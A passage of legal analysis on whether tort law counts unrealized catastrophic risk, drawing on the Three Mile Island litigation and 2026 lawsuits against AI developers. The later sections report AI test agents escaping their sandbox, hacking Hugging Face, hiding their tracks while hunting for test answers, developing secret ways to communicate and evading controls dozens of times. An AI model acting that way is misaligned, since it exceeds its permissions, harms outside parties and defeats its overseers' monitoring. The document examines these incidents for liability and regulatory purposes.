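An injunction avoids these sums. A plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction in federal court must show an irreparable injury that money cannot compensate for, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an order. A plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The death of a city would clearly be irreparable, but a 1 in 10,000 chance does not make it likely. State courts apply similar rules, and Adar and Perry found no sign that courts grant injunctions in negligence cases.

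*TransUnion* still lets people seek an injunction against a risk that is imminent and substantial. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide that gave each member roughly a 1-in-200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had almost half a million members, so the court expected two to four of them to fall ill. That reasoning does not help the city. Each person's cancer risk is separate, so a large enough group will almost certainly include a victim, but the catastrophe would kill all of the residents or none of them. The chance that a group of residents includes a victim is therefore 1 in 10,000, however large the group.

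A better precedent for the residents is a 1981 Illinois case about a toxic waste dump above an abandoned coal mine. The state's highest court ordered the operator to close the dump and remove the waste because serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but wrote separately that the required probability should fall as the threatened harm grows. His approach would apply the logic of the Hand formula to injunctions. If a court adopted it, a 1-in-10,000 chance might be enough when the danger was the loss of a city and the remedy cost $40 million. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are doubtful about suits to prevent an AI disaster, and the ordinary rule on probability supports their doubts.

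### Public nuisance

The Illinois plaintiffs relied on nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as the right to safe streets or clean water. Under the second *Restatement*, an interference may be unreasonable if it significantly threatens public health or safety, if a statute forbids the conduct, or if the conduct has lasting effects that the defendant knows about. One of the *Restatement*'s examples is storing explosives in the middle of a city. The neighbors need not wait for an explosion, because the danger itself interferes with public safety.

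State and local governments bring most of these suits, including some filed against AI companies in 2026, and they usually ask the court to make the defendant remove the danger. A private person can sue for damages only if she has suffered a harm different in kind from everyone else's. Every resident of a city faces the same risk of catastrophe, so the city government would have a better claim than its residents.

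The government would have to prove that the laboratory's risk was unreasonable, which again requires comparing the cost of containment with the danger it would remove. It would probably also have to show that the laboratory controlled the source of the danger. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 partly because the company did not control its pills after selling them. A laboratory testing agents on its own network has that control, but a developer whose customers run its model may not.

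California's government would have two advantages over the plant workers. It could point to a violation of the state's AI catastrophe law without showing that a fire was the kind of accident the legislature had in mind. It also receives summaries of developers' catastrophic risk assessments, so it could learn of a danger before anyone was hurt.

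## The Three Mile Island litigation

American courts have dealt with one near miss that could have harmed a whole region. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nearly all of the radioactive material stayed inside, and the plant's neighbors spent much of the next 24 years in court with the companies that built and ran it. They won some money and a ruling that the companies had breached their duty of care, but no judge or jury ever decided what the companies should pay for the disaster that did not happen.

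### The accident

The accident began at 4 a.m. on March 28, when a cooling water pump stopped. The backup pumps could not help because their valves were closed, which the operators did not know. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, as it should have, but then stuck open and let out cooling water until the fuel overheated. This account comes from *The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (2013), a presentation by Winston & Strawn, a law firm with a nuclear practice.

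Over the next few days the governor told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Nearly 200,000 people left, although his advice covered only a few thousand of them. The threat of a catastrophe had passed by April 4.

Little radiation escaped. Official estimates put the average dose to the two million people living nearest at about 1 millirem, or 1/500 of the annual federal limit for members of the public at the time.

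Investigators differed over how near the plant came to a disaster, and no court had to resolve the disagreement. A special inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 1980 that much of the fuel would have begun to melt within 30 to 60 minutes if the operators had not closed a second valve behind the stuck one. President Carter's commission on the accident thought that even after a full meltdown, the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have held most of the radioactivity, though it could not be certain. Engineers who inspected the reactor years later found that about half of the fuel had melted and that the steel vessel around it had held.

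### The Price-Anderson Act

The first money reached residents almost at once through a compensation system Congress had set up in 1957. Private companies had told Congress that they would not build reactors if a single accident could expose them to unlimited claims. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Each operator had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, and the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress added a layer between the two, requiring every reactor owner in the country to contribute up to $5 million after a large accident.

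At the time of the accident, private insurers provided $140 million of cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The federal share had shrunk to $85 million, as Judge Sylvia Rambo noted in *In Re Three Mile Island Litigation* (1985). That left $335 million for the reactor owners to contribute.

The Act could also have spared the plaintiffs from proving carelessness. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," defendants must give up defenses such as lack of fault, so victims need to prove only their losses and the cause. An accident qualifies only if the NRC finds that it released a substantial amount of radiation and has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage off the site (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, draft report for the NRC, 2021). The NRC decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island did not qualify.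 Because the test depends on what escaped, the NRC treated a reactor that came within minutes of disaster the same as one that had leaked slightly.

### Early payments and settlements

The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised people to evacuate. They gave families money for food and lodging and asked them to return what they did not use. The NRC reports that recipients sent back several thousand dollars. According to Winston & Strawn, about 3,000 claimants from the five-mile area received $1.4 million for living expenses and lost wages.

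Weeks after the accident, businesses and residents within 25 miles of the plant filed a class action. The defendants settled the claims for economic loss in September 1981 for $20 million, plus $5 million for a public health fund. Most businesses received two weeks of gross profits. In February 1983, 10,993 people shared $2.35 million for lost wages and evacuation costs, an average of about $214 each. Many of these claimants had only financial losses, which courts usually don't compensate in negligence suits. The settlement avoided a ruling on that point, so the payments are weak authority for a company that loses money because of someone else's escaped AI agent.

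Pennsylvania and some of its towns sued separately for their costs from the emergency. A trial judge ruled against them, but in 1983 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, revived the claim. The governments said that radioactive material had spread through the area and made public buildings temporarily unsafe, and the court thought this might count as physical harm to property. The governments settled the next year for $250,000 to the state and $235,000 to municipalities. A company that had to shut down intact computers to look for an intruding agent could make a similar argument, but it would have to persuade a court that a possible intruder in a computer is like radiation in a building.

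### The residents who feared a second accident

The plant's other reactor was shut down for refueling on the day of the accident, and its owner, Metropolitan Edison, wanted to restart it. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), a group of residents, argued that a restart would damage their psychological health and the stability of their communities. PANE wanted the NRC to study those effects under the federal law that requires agencies to examine the environmental consequences of their decisions.

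In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the group. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a risk "is, by definition, unrealized in the physical world". He thought the causal chain from the restart to a risk, to residents' perception of that risk, and then to illness was too long for the statute to cover, and he compared this limit to proximate cause in tort law. The reactor restarted in 1985.

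The decision does not support an AI developer who quotes Rehnquist's sentence to argue that a catastrophe that never happened has no place in a lawsuit. The Court was deciding what an agency must study, and it excluded distress caused by a risk. It did not say the NRC could ignore the physical damage an accident might do. The case also did not concern carelessness, which depends on risks that were still unrealized when the defendant acted. It is more useful to defendants facing claims for fear alone, which courts already restrict.

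### The injury suits and the 1988 amendments

More than 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation. In 1985 the defendants paid $14.25 million to settle the bodily injury and distress claims of 280 people, an average of about $51,000 each.

The other claims spent years moving between courts. Some plaintiffs sued in Mississippi because it allowed six years to file suit, while Pennsylvania allowed only two. The defendants moved the state cases to federal court, and in 1986 the Third Circuit sent them back because the Price-Anderson Act gave federal courts no authority over them.

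In 1988 Congress created a federal claim, called a public liability action, for any legal liability resulting from a nuclear incident, and let a single federal court hear all the claims from one accident. The law applied to suits already on file, so the injury cases came back to Judge Rambo's court. State law still supplies the rules for deciding these claims unless it is inconsistent with the federal Act.

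In 1981, a congressional audit office examined whether the Act covered an evacuation ordered because a release seemed imminent, if the release never came. Congress answered in the 1988 amendments by adding "precautionary evacuation" to the definition of public liability. The Act now covers an evacuation that state or local officials reasonably order because of an imminent danger of radiation, even if no radiation reaches anyone. It also covers the reasonable extra costs that state and local governments incur in responding, which Pennsylvania had to sue over.

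These provisions make the nuclear industry pay for some of the consequences of a near miss, but not for the danger itself. If 3,000 people left for a week, the plant's insurers would owe the same hotel costs and lost wages whether the plant had come close to destroying a city or the worst possible outcome had been a small leak.

### Whether the standard of care counted the danger of a meltdown

Before the injury claims could go further, the court had to decide what standard of care the companies owed. The Third Circuit had held in 1991 that federal law sets that standard for nuclear plants, because Congress gave federal regulators control over nuclear safety. The companies and the residents disagreed about which federal rules applied.

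The companies relied on the numerical limits in force in 1979, which capped the dose to anyone outside the plant at 0.5 rem a year and separately limited the concentration of radioactive material in air and water leaving the site. The residents preferred a rule requiring operators to keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", considering the available technology, the cost of improvements and the benefit to public health. That rule is close to the Hand formula. Judge Rambo combined the two. Releases above the limits would be a breach, and releases below a much lower set of design guidelines would not. For releases in between, a jury would decide whether the operators had used their best efforts.

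Judge Anthony Scirica's opinion for the Third Circuit in *In re TMI* (1995) adopted only the numerical limits. Under the regulations, the guidelines for "as low as is reasonably achievable" were not radiation protection standards. Scirica also thought that a flexible rule would give operators no real guidance and would let jurors judge "the adequacy of safety procedures at nuclear plants", which Congress had left to federal regulators.

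The companies admitted that radioactive concentrations at the edge of the site had exceeded the limit, but argued that they had not breached a duty to any particular resident because the excess had reached only the island, parts of the river and some uninhabited islands. Scirica disagreed and reasoned that a breach occurred when too much radiation crossed the boundary, whether or not anyone was there. Each resident would have to prove exposure, but only as part of causation.

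Under this ruling, breach depends on how much radiation escaped. If the reactor had come just as close to a full meltdown but the building had contained all the radiation, the operators would not have been in breach, even though they had made the same mistakes and run the same risk. A careful operator that released slightly too much radiation through bad luck would have been in breach, even if nobody had been in serious danger.

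The ruling counts unrealized harm in one narrow way, because one of the limits depends on the dose a person would have received by staying near the plant continuously, even if nobody did. This is nearly the "negligence in the air" that Cardozo rejected in *Palsgraf*. Scirica cited *Palsgraf* in a footnote and acknowledged that some future plaintiff might live too far away to be foreseeable, but he had no doubt that an operator should expect wind, rain and water to carry radiation to its neighbors.

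The Third Circuit was not asked, in either of the two questions before it, to decide whether the near-meltdown counted toward breach, and the residents did not need it to prove breach once the companies admitted exceeding the limit. The ruling is better evidence about who weighs catastrophic risk, because the court would not let jurors reweigh the dangers and costs of radiation that regulators had considered when they set the limits. But those limits concerned exposure, and the NRC dealt with the danger of a meltdown mostly through other rules, on equipment and operations. On Scirica's approach, breaking one of those rules would not have proved breach unless too much radiation also escaped.

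Arceneaux and colleagues report that most courts have followed the Third Circuit, while a few have applied the flexible rule or state tort law. They note that the numerical standard is clearer and harder for plaintiffs to meet. It also has limits. In *Cook v. Rockwell* (2015), a federal appeals court let landowners near a former nuclear weapons plant in Colorado rely on a verdict of nearly $1 billion under state nuisance law, although they had not proved the kind of damage the Price-Anderson Act requires.

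### Punitive damages and who would have paid them

The residents also sought punitive damages, alleging that the companies had ignored warnings about faulty equipment, falsified tests of how fast the reactor leaked, and knowingly broken the plant's operating rules. In 1984 the defendants had pleaded no contest to criminal charges of operating the plant in violation of NRC regulations.

Their main precedent was *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In 1974 she found that plutonium had contaminated her body and her apartment, and she died in a car crash days later. Her father sued over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that only federal regulators could punish it for unsafe practices. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that federal control of nuclear safety did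 not rule out punitive damages under state law. The parties later settled for $1.38 million.

*Silkwood* was not a Price-Anderson case, so Judge Rambo had to decide whether the same rule applied to Three Mile Island. In her 1985 opinion she wrote that she might have accepted the companies' argument if the Supreme Court had not decided *Silkwood*. She allowed punitive damages except where the money would come from the federal Treasury. She did not think punitive damages would increase operators' total liability, because the Act's cap would apply to them too.

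The question of punitive damages reached the Third Circuit after the 1988 amendments, and the court ruled for the residents on the same day it decided the standard of care. *In Re TMI* (McKee, 1995) relied on the statute, whose definition of public liability includes "any legal liability" and whose exceptions do not mention punitive damages. Congress had barred punitive awards only against defendants whom the government must indemnify, and only for accidents after August 20, 1988. A House committee had considered barring the use of insurance and government money to pay punitive awards but dropped the idea.

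Judge Theodore McKee said more about where the money for punitive damages would come from than about why the companies might deserve to pay them. The companies pointed out that Pennsylvania does not let a wrongdoer pass punitive damages on to its insurer. McKee answered that the industry's plants would share the cost equally if an award was large enough to reach the second layer of coverage. He worried more that early punitive awards would use up a limited fund before other victims were compensated. He told the trial court that it could put compensation first and could limit or refuse punitive damages to protect the fund.

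Spreading the award would protect victims but remove most of the deterrence. The pool now has 95 reactors, so the owner of one reactor would pay about 1 percent of any punitive award that reached the second layer, and its insurer would pay any award too small to reach it. Weil's charge for near misses works only if the careless company expects to pay it.

McKee does not rely on how near the plant came to disaster. He describes the companies' alleged conduct only to explain what the residents wanted to punish, and he never discusses what a full meltdown would have done. The danger could still have mattered at trial, because Pennsylvania allows punitive damages for reckless indifference to others' rights, and a jury deciding whether the operators were reckless could hardly have ignored what they were risking. Under the two 1995 rulings, a nuclear plaintiff cannot use the risk of a meltdown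 to prove breach but can probably use it to argue for punitive damages. The Supreme Court's later limits on punitive awards would make that argument harder today.

No jury heard it. Judge Rambo had ordered in 1982 that the residents must establish their claims for compensation first.

### The failure to prove dose and cause

The residents had to show that the accident had exposed them to radiation beyond the natural radiation everyone receives, and that this additional radiation had made them ill. Cancer is common and leaves no mark that identifies its cause. If the official dose estimates were right, the accident could hardly have caused anyone's illness.

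The residents' experts tried to prove much higher doses by modeling how a plume of gas might have moved over the hills and by studying damaged trees and residents' chromosomes. In 1996 Judge Rambo excluded most of this evidence as unreliable and ruled against all the remaining plaintiffs. In November 1999 the Third Circuit upheld her ruling against the ten plaintiffs whose claims had been chosen for a first trial. It revived the other plaintiffs' claims because they had never agreed to be bound by the test cases. Those claims also failed, and the NRC reports that the last of the litigation ended in 2003.

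A presidential commission created by the 1988 amendments looked for a way around this problem. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, it considered making small payments to everyone exposed to an increased risk, much like the risk-based damages that Adar and Perry propose. It rejected this idea in 1990 because people who stayed healthy would receive a windfall while people who fell ill would receive too little. It preferred to pay in proportion to the probability that the accident had caused the illness, above some minimum probability. Under that scheme, a person whose cancer had a 30 percent chance of coming from the accident might recover 30 percent of her loss. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but took no further action.

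Counting the risk of a full meltdown when judging breach would not have changed the result of the injury suits. The residents had already established breach, and the danger to other people could not show that radiation had caused their own cancers. Plaintiffs injured by AI agents may find causation easier to prove, since computer systems often record what an agent did. But a person who says that an agent copied her data and caused a fraud years later could have the same trouble as the residents.

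### What the near miss cost

The insurers paid about $71 million in all. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as damage payments, but Winston & Strawn's breakdown includes $29 million in legal expenses.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settling class actions | $34 million |
| Lawyers and other legal costs | $29 million |
| Research on health effects | $5 million |
| Costs of the evacuation | $1 million |
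| Settling other claims | $1 million |
| Total, after rounding | $71 million |

The NRC fined the companies $155,000. Regulators had wanted to fine them $725,000, but the law limited fines to $25,000 a month.

None of these sums measured the disaster that the companies had risked. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns at more than $200 billion. If the Three Mile Island accident had a 1-in-100 chance of ending that badly, the expected loss was $2 billion, or 28 times what the insurers paid. At 1 in 1,000, it was $200 million, or nearly three times what they paid. Both probabilities are invented, and if the containment building would have held, as President Carter's commission thought likely, the true expected loss may have been lower.

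Cleaning up the reactor cost about $975 million, nearly 14 times the liability payments. Property insurance covered $300 million and electricity customers about $125 million, while shareholders paid most of the rest. The reactor, which had opened in 1978, never ran again. A nuclear operator therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if its neighbors never sue. An AI laboratory whose agent escapes usually keeps its computers and its model, so it has less to lose from a near miss. More of the deterrence therefore has to come from liability or regulation.

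### What nuclear law has that AI law lacks

The 1995 ruling on breach depended on a federal licensing system. Expert agencies had been setting radiation limits since 1957, and the court could adopt a number that engineers knew how to measure. AI developers need no federal license. The laws in California, New York and Illinois let each developer write its own safety framework, and none of them sets a limit on escapes. A court hearing an AI case has no equivalent of the 0.5 rem limit, so jurors must judge for themselves whether the laboratory's safety procedures were adequate. They could therefore count the risk of catastrophe, and a developer would struggle to use the Third Circuit's ruling to prevent that.

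A licensing law could remove that room. If Congress prohibited any unauthorized connection out of an AI test network and courts treated the rule as the standard of care, the plant workers in the running example would prove breach by showing that the agent got out, without having to justify a $40 million safeguard. But a laboratory that nearly lost control of an agent inside the network would not be in breach, however large the danger. The laboratory could also argue, as the nuclear companies did, that obeying the rule was all the care it owed.

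Pooled insurance would be harder to copy. The nuclear pool provides more than $16 billion. Each site buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that, each of the 95 reactors would owe up to about $158 million, or about $15 billion in total. If only five companies trained the most advanced AI systems and each pledged as much as one reactor, they would raise $790 million. To match the reactors' $15 billion, each would have to pledge $3 billion. A pool that small would also be fragile, since one catastrophe might bankrupt several of its members.

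No accident has exceeded the first layer, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the nuclear pool has never had a real test. Because the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years. Congress would have to approve any payment beyond the limit, and the Act does not say where the money would come from. The full $16 billion would cover only 1.6 percent of the trillion-dollar catastrophe in the running example.

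The precautionary evacuation clause is probably the most useful part of the Act to borrow. Suppose an AI agent escapes and a government agency tells hospitals and power companies to disconnect their systems for two days. If the agent never reaches them, they have lost money without any physical damage, and a negligence suit would probably fail. A statute modeled on the 1988 amendments would make the developer pay those costs without requiring an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The payment would fall well short of the expected loss if the danger was very large, but the developer would owe it even when nobody was hurt.

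## The 2026 suits over AI agents that escaped their tests

AI's best-known near miss so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into another company's computers. State governments and nonprofit groups have since raised the episode in lawsuits from California to Florida. As of early December, no organization that the agents hacked appears to have sued for damages, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the claims described here.

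### The Hugging Face incident and later disclosures

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to cover their tracks, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active in the company's systems for about two and a half days, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

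*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a phrase Weil also uses for a near miss. As with Three Mile Island, it is hard to tell how close the attack came to catastrophe. The agents were trying to get test answers, and the published accounts describe no attempt to damage essential services. But the accounts do show that hundreds of agents could attack a company for days without their developer noticing.

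More incidents soon became public. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs list an intrusion into an Australian government health database, an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued. Some of the 80-plus incidents may have harmed nobody, so the count is better evidence of how often OpenAI's controls failed than of how much harm resulted.

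### A nonprofit that nobody hacked

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Hugging Face, which Nvidia had agreed to buy, had indicated that it would not take legal action. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

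LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce another statute, and LASST chose the state's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. The group alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or willful blindness, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber guardrails and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended.

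Knowledge is the hard part of this claim if nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack until it was over. LASST cites the California provision that stops a developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but removing that defense does not prove what a human knew. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision as covering AI "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff". That wording fits Hugging Face better than LASST, because LASST says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked it.

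LASST's own injury is that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted as such a loss the staff time an organization had spent responding to a practice that threatened its mission. LASST therefore has plausible standing to sue, but OpenAI can answer that educating regulators about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work.

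LASST does not need to prove any danger of catastrophe. If the access was unlawful, it was unlawful whether the agents could have shut down a power grid or only read five datasets. The danger matters mostly to the remedy. LASST seeks an injunction and no damages, and part of that injunction would stop OpenAI from knowingly using an unfair practice that "threatens serious harm on the public". A judge deciding how broad to make the order could consider what a later escape might do. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

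### Suits that began with ChatGPT

On June 1, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm from ChatGPT. The state's claims include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and it seeks damages, an injunction, disgorgement and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the same court on September 28 to act against OpenAI's development of new models.

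He asked for a temporary injunction against developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to National Law Review (2026). His evidence included the attack on Hugging Face, attempts to hack the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and reports that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases of agents evading controls. He also asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from advertising it as safe.

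Florida pleads negligence, but the escapes may not help it prove breach. Even on Porat's view, the court counts only the risks that the missing precaution would have reduced. A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide does not keep a test agent inside its network, so the danger from escaped agents cannot justify the filter. Florida would have to name a precaution that guards against both dangers, such as outside approval before each model's release, and show that it would have prevented the injuries to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could also object that the June complaint did not concern escapes and that a judge in Highlands County should not supervise research in San Francisco.

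On October 14, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They argue that ChatGPT wins users' trust and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps plan violence. Their claims rest on consumer protection and nuisance law, an approach that had won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

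The escapes also come up in eight states' suit against OpenAI. Kansas's attorney general told the court about agents "hacking into other companies" and developing secret ways to communicate, according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

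That demand is much broader than the injuries the states allege. They say a chatbot misled and harmed its users, and courts ordinarily fit an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. On this evidence, a judge could order changes to how ChatGPT talks to teenagers, but a limit on self-improving models would need separate proof that such research threatens the state's residents. OpenAI's public reply dealt with the ordinary harms. It described its protections for young users and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

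### Executives' predictions as evidence

On November 12, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want to block the companies from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The groups sued under the Unfair Competition Law and seek only an injunction.

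Of all these plaintiffs, the four groups rely most on the unrealized catastrophe, and much of their evidence is what the defendants' executives have said about it. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, last year put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The groups also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg's milder acknowledgment that superhuman AI raises safety concerns.

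Of these statements, only Amodei's includes a number, and it covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do. A court applying the Hand formula needs only the part of the risk that a particular precaution would remove. If Amodei's 25 percent is spread evenly over 25 years, at about 1 percent a year, and the loss would be $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The $40 million containment budget in the running example also prevents $10 million a year in fires, so it would be worth its cost if it removed more than $30 million, or 0.3 percent, of that $10 billion. Sealing one company's test network could plausibly do that, but Amodei's estimate doesn't show whether it would.

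The groups also ask for a precaution that would sacrifice far more than containment would. Stopping five companies' research would give up whatever benefits their models would have brought, including medical ones, and a court that followed Perry would count those losses. The groups would answer that even large benefits cannot justify a 1-in-4 chance of disaster. The companies could respond that a rival elsewhere would continue the research, so an order against these five might reduce the danger much less than it appears to.

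The statements are better evidence of what the companies knew. An executive who publicly warned of catastrophe cannot easily claim that nobody saw the danger. But Altman's 2015 prediction is weak evidence of OpenAI's assessment of any model, because he made it before the company existed. It could be more useful in Florida's suit, where Altman is a defendant and the state can use his words against him.

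Altman, Amodei and Musk have since supported an industrywide slowdown, according to CBS News. The nonprofits can cite this as agreement that the current pace is dangerous. The executives can reply that they meant a slowdown the whole industry agrees to, and that a court cannot create one by ordering five American companies to stop.

Companies may stop giving warnings if plaintiffs can use them as evidence, but this is less of a worry here than it was for internal estimates. The groups seek no damages, and executives had other reasons to make many of these remarks, which they addressed to the public and investors.

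### California's nuisance claim

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. He can bring the nuisance claim over a danger that has not yet injured anyone. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

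Much of California's case against OpenAI would fit a negligence complaint. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. He also alleges that the company had warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade and failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But Bonta does not have to connect any of these failures to a particular victim's loss.

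The alleged harm consists of the intrusions that happened and the danger of worse ones. Bonta cites possible attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions. He also objects that governments and businesses must pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. That cost is real even if no agent ever attacks them, much like the cost of evacuating from Three Mile Island.

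As evidence of the larger danger, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The passage gives no probability, and his case doesn't need one as precise as the Hand formula would. California argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its benefit to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This comparison of danger with benefit resembles the breach inquiry. But Bonta may count the danger to the whole public because he sues on its behalf, so the question of whether danger to strangers counts doesn't arise.

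The claim that OpenAI misled the public does not even depend on whether better oversight was worth its cost. If OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight and did not provide them, its statements were deceptive. Bonta could prove this with the company's public assurances and its records of the tests.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two named defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, which is 1 percent of the containment budget in the running example. If a court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face traced to the attack as a violation, the total would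 be $88 million. The injunction would address catastrophic risk directly, but the penalties would reflect it only by chance, because neither total depends on how dangerous the escapes were.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pointing to other labs is a weak defense, since *The T.J. Hooper* held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. The new safeguards are more relevant, because an injunction concerns the future. In response, Bonta points to an escape on September 20, after OpenAI had announced better security. He alleges that the company detected the agent within minutes but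 that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

### Why most of these plaintiffs avoided negligence

Of these plaintiffs, only Florida appears to have pleaded negligence. The table compares the claims available in California, including the claim that owners of hacked computers can bring under the computer-crime law. No owner appears to have brought that claim against OpenAI.

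| Claim | Injury the plaintiff must show | What the defendant must have done | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition, by a private plaintiff | Loss of some money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Injunction and restitution |
| Unfair competition, by the attorney general | None | The same | Injunction and penalties |
| Public nuisance, by the attorney general | None to any one person, if the public faces a substantial danger | Unreasonably interfered with a public right | Order to remove the danger |
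| Computer-crime law, by the computer's owner | Damage or loss, including the cost of checking for damage | Knowingly accessed the computer without permission | Damages and injunction |
| Negligence | Actual harm, usually to a person or property | Failed to take reasonable care | Damages |

The nonprofits have little choice of legal claim. The agents did not injure them in a way that negligence law recognizes, and a diverted staff budget is a purely economic loss. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they can sue over a small loss and seek a change in the companies' behavior. The state has more claims to choose from, but negligence would be of little use to it, because damages matching the cost of five exposed datasets would not change how OpenAI tests its models.

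The plaintiffs also don't have to prove under these claims that an untaken precaution would have cost less than the loss it would have prevented. They can prove a practice unlawful just by showing that it violated a statute, and fraudulent by showing that it involved a misleading statement. If they call a practice unfair, the court may still have to weigh competing interests, because one test that California courts use compares the harm to victims with the usefulness of the conduct. A judge applying that test can consider the possible catastrophe, as in nuisance, without settling on its probability.

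Because of this choice, a win for these plaintiffs will give others little guidance on whether an unrealized catastrophe counts toward breach, or whether a person with an ordinary injury can then recover. A finding that OpenAI's testing was an unfair practice would not by itself decide whether the company owes damages to the next organization its agents hack.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove

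Hugging Face could plead a claim under the computer-crime law first, because it covers the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything. That would avoid the usual bar on recovering purely economic losses. If OpenAI showed that nobody there knew about the access, the claim would probably fail and Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence.

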